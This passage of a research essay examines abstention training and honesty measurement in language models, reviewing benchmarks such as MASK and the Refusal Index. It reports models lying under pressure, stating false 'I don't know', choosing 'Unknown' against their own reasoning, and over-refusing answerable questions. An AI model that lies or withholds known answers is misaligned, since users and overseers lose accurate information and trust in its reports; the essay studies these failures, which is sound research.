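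For lapses, the result of training depends on the prompts the developer uses to measure confidence. Under a plain prompt, the model confidently gives the right answer and training reinforces it, but under a preamble that causes a lapse, training reinforces the wrong answer. Sampling each question under several framings would expose many of these cases. In *HACK*, the sets of questions on which a model lapsed under two kinds of preamble overlapped by only 29% to 47%, so answers that agree under one framing will often conflict across several.

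To meet a correctness target, the model must distinguish these errors from right answers that it holds just as firmly. If it has no signal that separates the two, it can still fit the labels in two ways. It can memorise the training questions, learning to say "I don't know" about the seahorse emoji while still claiming that other nonexistent emoji exist. Or it can decline all questions about emoji, including those it knows.

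The published results are consistent with this account but don't settle which of the two happens. Cheang and colleagues report refusals only for the test questions, so the low refusal rate for associated errors could mean that the model memorised the training examples or that it barely learned them. The model also refused 29.5% of the questions it could answer correctly, so refusals do spread beyond its errors. Xu and colleagues trained models to reject wrong answers and found that confident errors persisted more often than other errors. The models also tended to reaffirm confident errors when prompted to reconsider. To see what a model has learned, a developer could compare its refusal rates on the training questions, on new questions that produce the same kind of error, and on questions about the same topics that it used to answer correctly.

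Wang and colleagues found that refusal training also weakens when the model can guess from a pattern. They trained models to say "I don't know" about people who were absent from the training text. When surnames predicted other details more reliably, the models refused less often and were worse at recalling the people they had read about. Models of every size tested, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, showed this decline. Some of the guesses may have been reasonable, though. If a surname predicts a birth city nine times in ten, and the new people follow the same pattern, guessing would earn more reward than refusing as long as the penalty for a wrong answer was below about 9.

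Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically, for a simplified kind of learner, that this problem comes with the ability to generalise. If a learner only memorised its examples, its errors would be easy to detect because anything new would look unfamiliar, but it could answer almost nothing new. A learner that generalises well has to use the patterns in its data, so it will be overconfident about some of the exceptions. If that carries over to language models, removing false sentences from the training text will not remove all misconceptions.

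Lapses may be easier to learn under a correctness target, because they seem easier to detect from the model's activations. In *HACK*, abstaining on low confidence worked well for errors in general but missed many confident lapses, while classifiers on activations caught confident lapses and errors in general at similar rates. Training a classifier with extra examples of confident lapses improved it slightly. But even if the model can learn to say "I don't know" for a lapse, the right answer is a better target. The model gave that answer to the plain question, so the developer can use it as the target for the other framings too.

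### Honest mistakes that still do harm

If confident errors are honest mistakes, as Yona and colleagues hold, abstention training has no dishonesty to correct. If nothing inside the model marks the belief as false, training can only teach it to disclaim beliefs more or less at random, and users can then no longer take "I don't know" as a sign that the model is in doubt. Better training data, or a source the model can consult when it answers, would address the error itself. Cheang and colleagues likewise recommend outside fact-checking, and Xu and colleagues report that retrieving documents and having several models debate can reduce confident errors but not eliminate them.

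One obvious objection is that honesty doesn't help the person who relies on a wrong answer. A patient who takes the wrong dose is harmed just as much if the model believed what it said, and may be more likely to take it because the answer showed no doubt. Larger models know more, but this is slow to fix the problem. The models that Tan and colleagues tested made about as many self-consistent errors at every size, and associated errors are most common on the well-known subjects that people are likely to ask about.

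The reply is right about the harm, but it supports abstention training only if the training prevents that harm. By Cheang and colleagues' figures, training on associated errors would still have failed to prevent two thirds of them. A developer might have the model decline all questions about drug doses, accepting the loss of many right answers. Even when sure of a particular dose, the model could then truthfully say that it declines such questions because its answers are too often wrong.

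The honest-mistake argument doesn't apply to lapses. The model that answered "Arctic fox" already had the right answer, so it needed no new knowledge. Its answer was also not honest by the definition in *Truthful AI*. Here the developer can improve both honesty and accuracy by training the model to give the same answer however the user frames the question.

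## Lucky guesses and answers given with stated doubt

The two targets also conflict over lucky guesses, where the model is right but unsure. A correctness target requires the model to state these answers, which can teach it to present guesses as facts. If the model declines to answer, as a confidence target requires, the user misses some right answers. Yona and colleagues propose that the model instead give the answer and say how sure it is.

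### When a guess counts as knowledge

Developers who label questions by correctness usually take a right answer as proof of knowledge. *GRAIT* (2025), which describes how to select examples for refusal training, states the same rule. If a model guesses at random on a set of four-option questions, it will get about a quarter of them right, and those will count as known. In R-Tuning's format, the training text for each of these ends with "I am sure".

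Taking ten samples helps only if the threshold is high enough. The table assumes 1,000 four-option questions, of which the model knows 400 and guesses blindly on 600. The last column shows how each rule treats a question that the model partly knows and answers correctly 60% of the time.

| Rule for "known" | Blind guesses that pass | Guesses among the "known" labels | Chance that a half-known question passes |
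|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 1 sample | 25% | 27% | 60% |
| Right in at least 1 of 10 | 94% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| Right in at least 3 of 10 | 47% | 42% | 99% |
| Right in at least 5 of 10 | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Right in at least 7 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 38% |

The threshold of 0.1 in *Alignment for Honesty* admits far more guesses than a single sample does. A threshold of 0.5 excludes most guesses. Raising it further excludes few more guesses and starts to exclude many questions the model half knows.

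*BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark for honesty, uses a similar rule. It counts a model as knowing the answer to any question it gets right on the first try. For the other questions, it takes twenty more samples, and the model "potentially knows" the answer if more than a quarter are correct. Random guessing would pass this second test on 38% of four-option questions. This flaw matters little for the benchmark's own questions, which are open-ended, but the rule would work poorly for a multiple-choice exam.

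All these figures assume that the model guesses independently in each sample. If it always picked option B when guessing, its ten samples would agree, and a quarter of such questions would pass any threshold because B would be correct. A confidence target would also fail, since the agreement would make the guess look like a firm belief. Shuffling the options between samples would expose the problem.

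A developer can avoid thresholds by keeping the share of right answers as the label. For *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a model knows the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers per question and used each as a separate training example, marked right or wrong. If the model guesses blindly among four options, such a classifier should learn to predict about 25%, which is the model's actual chance of being right.

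### What a model learns from mislabelled guesses

The model doesn't know the answer whether its guess turns out right or wrong, so it has little basis for telling lucky guesses from unlucky ones. What it learns therefore depends on which label is more common. With one sample per question, three quarters of the blind guesses get the target "I don't know", so the model should mostly learn to decline. In R-Tuning's format, it should learn to give "I am sure" a probability of about 25%, which is a fair estimate of its chance of being right.

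With a threshold of 0.1, 94% of the targets for these questions are firm answers, so the model learns to answer firmly even when it has no idea. On new questions of this kind, it will pick an option, state it as fact, and be wrong three times out of four. Yona and colleagues call the result of such labels "hallucinated" confidence, and the opposite mistake, a target of "I don't know" for a fact the model knows, hallucinated uncertainty.

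Rewards for correct answers are less vulnerable to lucky guesses, because luck averages out over many attempts. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses λ points, a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 − 0.75λ on average. This is below 0, the score for abstaining, whenever λ is above one third.

Blind luck also matters much less when there are no options to choose from. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) asked six leading models questions about documents without showing them the documents, and told them to guess. Chance alone would give right answers to only about 3% of the questions, all of them yes/no or two-option questions. A model that gets an open question right with low confidence probably has some knowledge of the answer, and *HACK* found many such answers on questions that models did know. It is reasonable to treat these answers as known.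 The greater risk is that training teaches the model to withhold them.

### Right answers lost by declining

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) estimates how often models decline questions they could answer. Researchers took true/false questions on which models had abstained and asked them again without the option "unknown". Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share α of these questions and guesses on the others. The share it gets right is then

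P = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 2P − 1.

The models got between 52.5% and 83.4% of the questions right, depending on the model and dataset, so they knew the answers to an estimated 5% to 67% of them. The overall estimate was 32%. If the models also held some misconceptions, they would do worse than chance on those questions, and the true share of known answers would be higher.

Training can similarly reduce the number of right answers. In the experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, refusal training reduced accuracy on Natural Questions from 24.7% to 15.9%, a loss of more than a third of the right answers, as on TriviaQA. The loss can also be small. When Bottman and Oblomkov used a penalty just above break-even, the model declined 11% of the problems that it had solved in at most five of eight samples, and 1% of the rest. But of the problems that a model declined after training with Reinforced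 Hesitation's mildest penalty, a copy trained without a penalty got 33.6% right.

The lost answers may all be of one kind. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which studied training with another model as the grader, as few as twelve rejected answers can make the trained model stop answering a whole category of questions. Its accuracy and abstention rate would not reveal this. When the researchers prevented the model from refusing, it still gave the answers, so its "I don't know" was false. In the same experiments, a vote among the model's own sampled answers worked as well as an answer key for teaching abstention, as long as the developer checked the cut-off on a labelled sample.

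### The price of fewer errors

The better a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the fewer right answers it must give up. AUROC measures this separation. Most of the published values that Yona and colleagues reviewed were between 0.70 and 0.85, including an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

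Their simulation used 25,000 made-up answers and no language model. They drew each answer's confidence score from one of two overlapping distributions, so that right answers tended to score high and wrong ones low, and then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect. At an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% discarded 52% of the right answers.

Of every 1,000 questions, the simulated model initially gets 750 right and 250 wrong. At the stricter cut-off, it gets 360 right and 50 wrong and declines 590, including 390 it would have got right. The 50 wrong answers are 5% of all questions, but about 12% of the answers it still gives. With the same two distributions, reducing errors to 5% of the answers *given* would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers.

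The loss of right answers became negligible (below 5%) only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches this level on questions that depend on a model's knowledge.

Two sets of scores can have the same AUROC but lose very different numbers of right answers when questions are declined, so the exact figures from the invented test shouldn't be read as a forecast for real models. In that test of 1,000 questions, the AUROC is 0.81, and declining the 400 unsure questions cuts errors from 420 to 100 while losing only 80 of the 580 right answers, or 14%. Real models show the same trade-off on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors, while those that made few errors also declined many questions they could have answered.

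### Matching the wording to the confidence

Yona and colleagues argue that this loss comes from allowing the model only two responses. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right. If it can only answer or decline, it must either state 40 falsehoods or withhold 60 right answers. If it can hedge, with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably", the user gets all 60 right answers, and the 40 wrong ones come with a warning. They call this *faithful uncertainty*, and they redefine a hallucination as a confident error, one stated without a suitable hedge. A wrong answer with a suitable hedge therefore doesn't count as a hallucination, so a fall in hallucinations by this definition is not comparable with a fall in errors.

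They measure faithfulness by splitting a response into separate claims. Each claim A gets two scores:

- conf(A) is the model's intrinsic confidence: 1 minus the share of its sampled answers that contradict A.
- dec(A) is the claim's *decisiveness*: the probability that a reader would give to A, judging only by the wording.

For a response with N claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|,

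where the sum runs over the claims. Take the bridge that a model dated to 1931 in three samples out of ten, and suppose that all ten also call it a suspension bridge. The response "It is a suspension bridge that opened in 1931" makes both claims with a decisiveness of 1. The gaps are 0 and 0.7, which average 0.35, so the faithfulness is 0.65. If the model writes "It is a suspension bridge that possibly opened in 1931", and readers take "possibly" to mean 40%, the gaps are 0 and 0.1, and the faithfulness rises to 0.95.

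The calculation does not use the year the bridge actually opened. A model that says without hedging, in every sample, that a seahorse emoji exists gets a perfect score of 1, even though there is no such emoji.

### Why the score averages over confidence levels

A plain average of faithfulness would give too high a score to a model that never hedges but is usually confident. Suppose its confidence is 1 for 90 answers and 0.1 for another 10, and it states all 100 without hedging. Its average faithfulness is 0.91, even though it misrepresents its confidence in all 10 uncertain answers.

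Researchers therefore use *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands with equal weight. In the example, only two bands contain answers, and their averages are 1 and 0.1, so the score is 0.55. A model that never expresses doubt scores 0.5 if its answers are spread over all ten bands.

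Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for wording that is independent of confidence. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, but one that presented every answer as 50% likely to be right would score 0.75, even though its wording is also independent of its confidence. It scores higher because a decisiveness of 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the model's confidence. Users learn nothing from such hedging, so a score of 0.75 or below is weak evidence that a model adapts its wording to its confidence.

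The bands cause another problem when a model's confidence covers only a narrow range, which leaves some bands nearly empty. A revised score, cMFG*, covers only the range the model uses. It puts the same number of answers in each band and weights each band by its width.

### How far models fall short

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets in *MetaFaith*. They took 20 extra samples for each response and had another model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, compare the claims and rate their decisiveness. Its ratings correlated at about 0.67 with those of human readers, so the scores are fairly noisy.

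Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. They often answered without expressing doubt even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. Asking them to express doubt raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best request for each dataset, though the wording of the request made little difference.

The MetaFaith method uses a language model to write a more elaborate instruction, which describes the model receiving it as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. These instructions raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and 0.24 compared with a simple request. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, GPT-4o-Mini's score rose from 0.57 to 0.75. The gain is large, but the final score is no better than the score for hedging every answer equally.

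Liu, Yona and colleagues also found that methods for making confidence match the facts can reduce faithfulness. Two of the three they tried lowered cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Some of this drop may come from how cMFG is calculated. If all ten bands contain answers, even the worst possible wording scores 0.25, so any score below that means some bands were empty. The result still fits the finding that faithfulness and accurate calibration are only weakly related across datasets.

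### Training with metacognitive feedback

Training has produced larger gains than prompting. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to report their own confidence and to judge how well they had done so. The method, RLMF, works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer and attaches a confidence score from 0 to 1 to each sentence.
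2. The reward is higher when these scores match the agreement among the model's samples. It also includes terms for right answers, for calibration against the facts and for the correct format.
3. The model predicts what share of its scores were close to its intrinsic confidence. If its scores were more faithful than average, an accurate prediction makes that success count for more in training.
4. After training, a second model replaces the scores with suitable hedges.

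The third step multiplies the advantage from faithful scores by 1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)². If three of four scores were close, the actual share is 0.75, so predicting 0.75 gives Z = 1 and predicting 0.25 gives Z = 0.75.

They trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics. The table shows average cMFG*, with accuracy in brackets.

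| Method | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 (31%) | 0.54 (55%) |
| MetaFaith instruction | 0.67 (28%) | 0.63 (51%) |
| Reinforcement learning without the third step | 0.77 (40%) | 0.51 (59%) |
| RLMF, numerical scores | 0.84 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| RLMF, scores turned into words | 0.82 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |

With MetaFaith instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini-3-Flash 0.66 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 0.70, although they answered 69% to 78% of the questions correctly. A small model can therefore express its uncertainty more faithfully than a model that knows much more. On PopQA, the RLMF models' expressed confidence also matched their intrinsic confidence at both low and high levels, which would not happen if they hedged every answer equally.

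RLMF's reward also depends on the answer key, which means it isn't a pure confidence target. A second model writes the hedges using scores from the model that produced the answer, so the finished response may be faithful even if the answering model could not have expressed its uncertainty in words.

### Real doubt and learned phrases

Yona and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model learns to sound doubtful without learning to detect its own doubt. For example, it might hedge whenever a question mentions someone obscure, whether or not it is sure of the answer.

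Some of MetaFaith's success may be of this kind. When Liu, Yona and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness from the instructions and kept the examples of hedging, four models still achieved about half to three quarters of the improvement on PopQA. The rest required the description, but a description can also change a model's style.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, considered that models might use hedges consistently but differently from people. A model might say "perhaps" when it is fairly sure, and users could learn to read it that way. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they calculated the average intrinsic confidence behind each phrase. This average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 within the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

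The models' average confidence was also similar from phrase to phrase, although their confidence in individual answers covered nearly the full range. For most models, the phrases ranked in much the same order of confidence across datasets, but partly because the models were more confident when they did not hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A hedge from this model was therefore a sign of some doubt, but its wording gave little consistent indication of how much.

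Yona and colleagues reply that researchers need causal tests, which change a model's internal state and check whether its wording changes to match. A simpler test would compare questions about equally obscure people, some that the model answers the same way every time and some that it answers inconsistently. If it hedges equally on both, it has learned a rule to hedge about obscure people. RLMF's good results on mathematics after training on PopQA make such a narrow rule less likely, though a model could still have learned to hedge on whatever looks difficult.

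### What the proposal can and can't do

The main argument for faithful uncertainty is that it depends only on the model's own state. A model with 60% confidence in an answer has to detect that confidence and choose words to match. It can do this without determining whether the answer is true, or whether such answers are right 60% of the time. Yona and colleagues conclude that the problem is solvable in principle, unlike separating all truths from all errors.

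That argument is convincing, but it assumes that researchers can agree on what the model's state is. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared three measures of confidence on the same written reasoning. For QwQ-32B on a set of expert questions, the measures averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. Wording that is faithful by one measure can therefore be overconfident by another. The study also found that training models to reason at length did not in itself make their wording more faithful, and that instructions that helped other models mostly did not help reasoning models.

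Faithful hedging leaves misconceptions uncorrected. In the invented test, a perfectly faithful model hedges 400 answers, 80 of them right, and states the other 600 without hedging, including the 100 misconceptions. Yona and colleagues consider the worry that their proposal will distract developers from adding the knowledge that would correct these misconceptions, and reply that developers already have strong incentives to add it. They also consider the view that models contain a hidden representation of truth that better probes could find. They think the search is worthwhile, but doubt that such a representation covers every obscure fact.

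Users may also prefer firm answers, and a model that hedges constantly can seem incompetent. The reply is that faithful uncertainty isn't meant for creative writing, and that in a long response the model can flag just one date or one line of code. This limits the annoyance but doesn't show that people will choose a hedged answer over a firm one. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's responses 83% of the time, but the alternatives came from models that had also been told to express uncertainty. Judges also preferred RLMF's hedges to those of an earlier training method at least 95% of the time. Both comparisons were between ways of hedging, not between hedging and false certainty.

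### When to refuse

A hedged answer is useful only if the answer carries some information and the reader can act on the doubt. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for someone's birthday, none was worth passing on. It could have said "possibly 3 July", but a reader may remember the date and forget the "possibly". "I don't know" describes the model's state just as well and doesn't give the reader a false date to remember. It is also better than a hedged answer when the model would be guessing blindly in a multiple-choice exam or is asked about something that doesn't exist.

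Refusal is also safer where a mistake would be serious, as with a drug dose, or where the hedge will get lost, as when a program filling in a form may copy the year and drop the "probably". The model can still explain why it is refusing. Yona and colleagues point out that "I do not recall" and "it depends on what you meant" call for different next steps from the user.

A model that can look something up often doesn't need to hedge or refuse. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes an experiment with 64 cases in which the visible information did not settle the answer. The model gave a definite answer anyway in 21 of them, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. A roughly even split is to be expected, because the researchers had paired each prompt with two sets of hidden facts, one that made the answer right and one that made it wrong. An automatic controller, which had no information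 about whether an answer was right, then requested the missing evidence whenever an answer lacked support. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 lucky ones, which the evidence now supported.

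## Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

The choice of score can determine which training target looks more honest, even before anyone trains a model. The table compares two ideal models on the invented test of 1,000 questions. The confidence follower declines the 400 questions it is unsure about, and the correctness follower declines the 420 it would get wrong.

| Score | Confidence follower | Correctness follower |
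|---|---|---|
| Prudence | 76.2% | 100% |
| Over-conservativeness (lower is better) | 13.8% | 0% |
| Honesty score | 81.2% | 100% |
| Choices that match the model's original confidence | 100% | 82% |

The first three rows use the formulas from *Alignment for Honesty*, which depend on the answer key and favour the correctness follower. The last row reverses the order, because the correctness follower declines to answer where it has misconceptions and gives its lucky guesses as answers. Replacing "right" with "confident" throughout the honesty score gives the confidence follower 100% and the correctness follower 81.7%, nearly the reverse of their original scores.

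An honesty score that uses only the answer key can't show whether a model says what it believes. To show that, researchers also need to measure the model's belief separately.

### What MASK compares

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of lying that includes such a measurement. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

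1. *Pressure.* The model gets a prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state something false. It might have to draft a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass.
2. *Belief.* The model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as its belief. Where the prompt itself supplies the facts, there is no need for this step.
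3. *Comparison.* A second language model works out what each response asserts. A program then compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth, to measure accuracy.

A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, whether or not the belief is true.

The automated labels agreed with hand labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up question without the pressure, whether its previous statement had been true. Excluding evasive responses, its answers agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that most of the lies are real contradictions rather than grading errors.

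MASK doesn't check for intent, because its prompts supply the motive to lie. If a pressure prompt confuses the model, the resulting mistake could therefore count as a lie. Some prompts, including about half of those that request disinformation, ask for the false claim outright, so MASK partly measures how willing a model is to follow a dishonest instruction.

### Evasion and missing beliefs

The main honesty score in MASK is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of examples on which the model lies. The score also rises when the model avoids taking a position under pressure or has "no belief" (its neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge), because neither outcome counts as lying.

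The table shows how much this matters. All figures are percentages. "Neither" combines evasion and missing beliefs. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives honest statements as a share of honest statements and lies together.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Accuracy | Honest, of honest and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 23.0 | 51 |
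| Llama-3.1-405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 78.6 | 33 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 72.5 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 64 |

Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of these models, has the best honesty score even though it states its belief in only 13.9% of cases. In most cases, it either has no belief to contradict or avoids the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet states its belief more than three times as often, but its honesty score is 13.5 points lower.

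This complicates the paper's best-known result, that models trained with more computing power tended to know more but also to lie more. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a Spearman's rank correlation of +87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. This statistic measures how closely two orderings agree, from −100% to 100%.

Part of the negative correlation between model size and honesty may exist because small models have fewer beliefs. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases where the model had no belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative. It disappeared under a stricter test, which ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it lied even once. The results support the claim that scale alone does not make models more honest, but they give weaker support to the claim that it makes them less honest.

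Later models have scored much higher. The best honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard that uses 500 private examples, are about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with it and 72.3% without it, so how a model is run can change its score substantially.

Claude Sonnet 4's score of 95.3% means that it lied in about 5% of cases. The other 95% includes evasion and missing beliefs, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If that range holds for Claude Sonnet 4, it stated its belief in about 60% to 70% of cases.

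Abstention training could raise a model's honesty score without changing how it behaves under pressure. Suppose a model lies in 40% of the examples. Training then teaches it to say "I don't know" to the neutral question in a quarter of those, but it still makes the same false statements under pressure. Those cases now count as "no belief", so its measured lying rate falls to 30%. A developer can guard against this by using the beliefs measured both before and after training.

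### What MASK leaves out

MASK does not test whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, so under MASK it would count as having no belief about the date. It presented each guess as fact, but none could count as a lie because the model had no consistent answer to contradict.

In the invented test, this excludes most of the 400 unsure questions, including the lucky guesses. A model could answer every excluded question with a guess and still get a perfect honesty score.

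MASK also misses the opposite fault, where a model knows the answer but says "I don't know" under pressure. It counts this response as evasion, because Ren and colleagues chose to measure false claims about the world and leave out cases where a model withholds the truth. But a false "I don't know" is the main honesty risk of the correctness target, so a good MASK score is little evidence that abstention training has avoided it.

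### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *Refusal Index*, a score for how well a model chooses which questions to decline. The index is the Spearman correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

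Measuring both probabilities directly would take many samples per question, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, and must answer the ones it refused in the second. This sorts the questions into four groups, by whether the model first refused and whether its answer was right.

They assume that each question has a hidden score for refusal and another for error, that the two follow a joint normal distribution, and that the model refuses or errs when the relevant score passes a threshold. They find the correlation ρ between the hidden scores that best fits the four counts, and convert it:

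Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

In the invented test, the confidence follower refuses 320 questions it would get wrong and 80 it would get right, and answers 100 wrong and 500 right. Its Refusal Index is about 0.82, and the correctness follower's is 1. The index therefore compares refusals with whether the model's answers would be correct, as the honesty score does. Pan and colleagues explicitly define knowing as being able to give the correct answer.

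The same calculation could measure against confidence instead of correctness if "wrong" were replaced by "unsure". The two models would then swap scores, with 1 for the confidence follower and about 0.82 for the correctness follower. This version takes more compute because a researcher would need several answers to each question to see which questions the model is unsure of.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models that knew more were not reliably better at choosing what to refuse. GPT-4.1 got 34% of all questions right, refused 6%, and had an index of 0.28, while Claude Sonnet 4 got only 9% right and refused 85% but had an index of 0.52. Across the models, accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the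 index, and model family predicted the index better than size or accuracy did.

They also gave five models four prompts, each asking for more caution than the last. Refusal rates changed considerably, but the index was fairly stable. Its standard deviation across the prompts averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% to 47% for the other measures. Telling a model to be careful therefore seems to make it refuse more often without making it much better at choosing which questions to refuse. Gemma-3-12B was an exception, as the index's standard deviation was 23% of its mean.

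A model with a low index may be stating either misconceptions that it firmly holds, which is honest, or guesses that it is unsure of, which is not. Pan and colleagues found that the index correlated at 85% with an estimate based on 100 samples per question. That estimate also measures refusals against correct answers, so the agreement supports the two-pass method but does not distinguish between the two explanations.

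### Refusals that may not come from doubt

A model can also refuse to answer because of how the question is laid out. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested this on three small models from 2026, using 1,000 logic questions that all had definite answers. Each question asked whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. The models saw the questions first with the options "True" and "False", and then with "Unknown" added.

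When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On the harder of the two question sets, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" 69.4% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding the option had little effect on four multiple-choice exams.

When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the extra option almost as often. One response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers conclude that models may have learned to imitate abstention instead of expressing real doubt.

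The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. A model that uses "Cerulean" to mark uncertainty may really be uncertain. When the extra option was removed, the models beat chance on the questions they had refused, but their average of about 66% is also what one would expect if they were about 66% sure of each answer. Accuracy on forced answers doesn't measure confidence, so even high accuracy can't show that a refusal was insincere.

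In logic questions, "unknown" usually means that the premises don't settle the answer, rather than that the model doesn't know it. When asked to explain their refusals, the models attributed at least 94.6% of them to the question being unanswerable, so many of the supposed abstentions may have been wrong answers.

The models' written reasoning provides stronger evidence. The researchers used a classifier to identify the conclusion of each piece of reasoning. When a model chose "Unknown", the classifier found that its reasoning had concluded "true" or "false" 78% of the time, and about half of those conclusions were correct. A model that concludes "true" and then selects "Unknown" is not reporting its conclusion. However, the classifier makes mistakes. When "Unknown" was not an option, it identified the right answer from 65.6% of the reasoning, while the models' final answers were right 79.4%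 of the time.

Training appears to contribute to the effect. In the smaller Gemma 4 models, versions tuned to follow instructions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions, but this gap mostly disappeared in the larger models. The researchers suggest that tuning rewards abstention in the same way whether a question has no answer or is merely hard, so a small model may learn to abstain in general.

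A more direct test, which needs no answer key, would be to ask the model the true-or-false version of each refused question ten times with random sampling. The refusal probably reflects doubt if the model's answers are split, and probably doesn't if the model gives the same answer every time but chooses "Unknown" when it can.

### What to report about an abstention method

Published results often leave out the information needed to separate honesty from accuracy. In *Alignment for Honesty*, for example, the model trained with the Multisample method declined 15.89% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, but this percentage doesn't show whether the refusals were honest. They were honest if the original model was unsure of those answers, but if it was sure, the training taught it to deny what it knew.

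A report on an abstention method should therefore state:

- **The original model's confidence and correctness on each test question**, with the method and cut-off used to measure confidence. This sorts the questions into the four cases.
- **What the trained model did in each case**: how often it declined, answered correctly and answered wrongly. The refusal rates for misconceptions and lucky guesses are the most informative.
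- **What the trained model answers when it may not decline**, and how consistently. If it gives its old answer every time, its refusal may be a changed report and not a changed belief.
- **How refusals vary with the wording and format of the question**, including whether the prompt offers "I don't know" as an option.
- **Lies, honest statements, evasions and missing beliefs as separate figures**, if the report includes a test such as MASK. Beliefs measured before training should be part of the comparison.

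Sampling the original model ten times on each test question would supply the data for the first item. Many developers already do this with their training questions, so the extra computation is modest.

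## Which target serves honesty as an alignment goal

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, value honesty largely because people will have to rely on models for things they can't check. People can look up when a bridge opened, but not whether a model has noticed a flaw in its own plan or has a goal it hasn't mentioned. In such cases, the habits a model learns from abstention training may matter more than the trivia questions developers use to teach them.

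### Where nobody can check the answer

The confidence target trains a model to report what it favours. A model that learned this perfectly would still state its misconceptions, but users could take every unhedged answer as the model's actual view and every "I don't know" as real doubt. Developers can also make labels for questions that no person can answer, because the labels come from the model itself.

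In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic made this second advantage a rule for their experiments. They tried to make models more honest without using any labels from the situations they tested, because honesty matters most where people can't verify the answer. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. If a model consistently behaves as though Toronto were the capital of France, saying so is an error but not a lie. If it generally knows that the capital is Paris but says "Toronto" in a moment of confusion, they count that as a lie, much as *HACK* classes lapses as dishonest.

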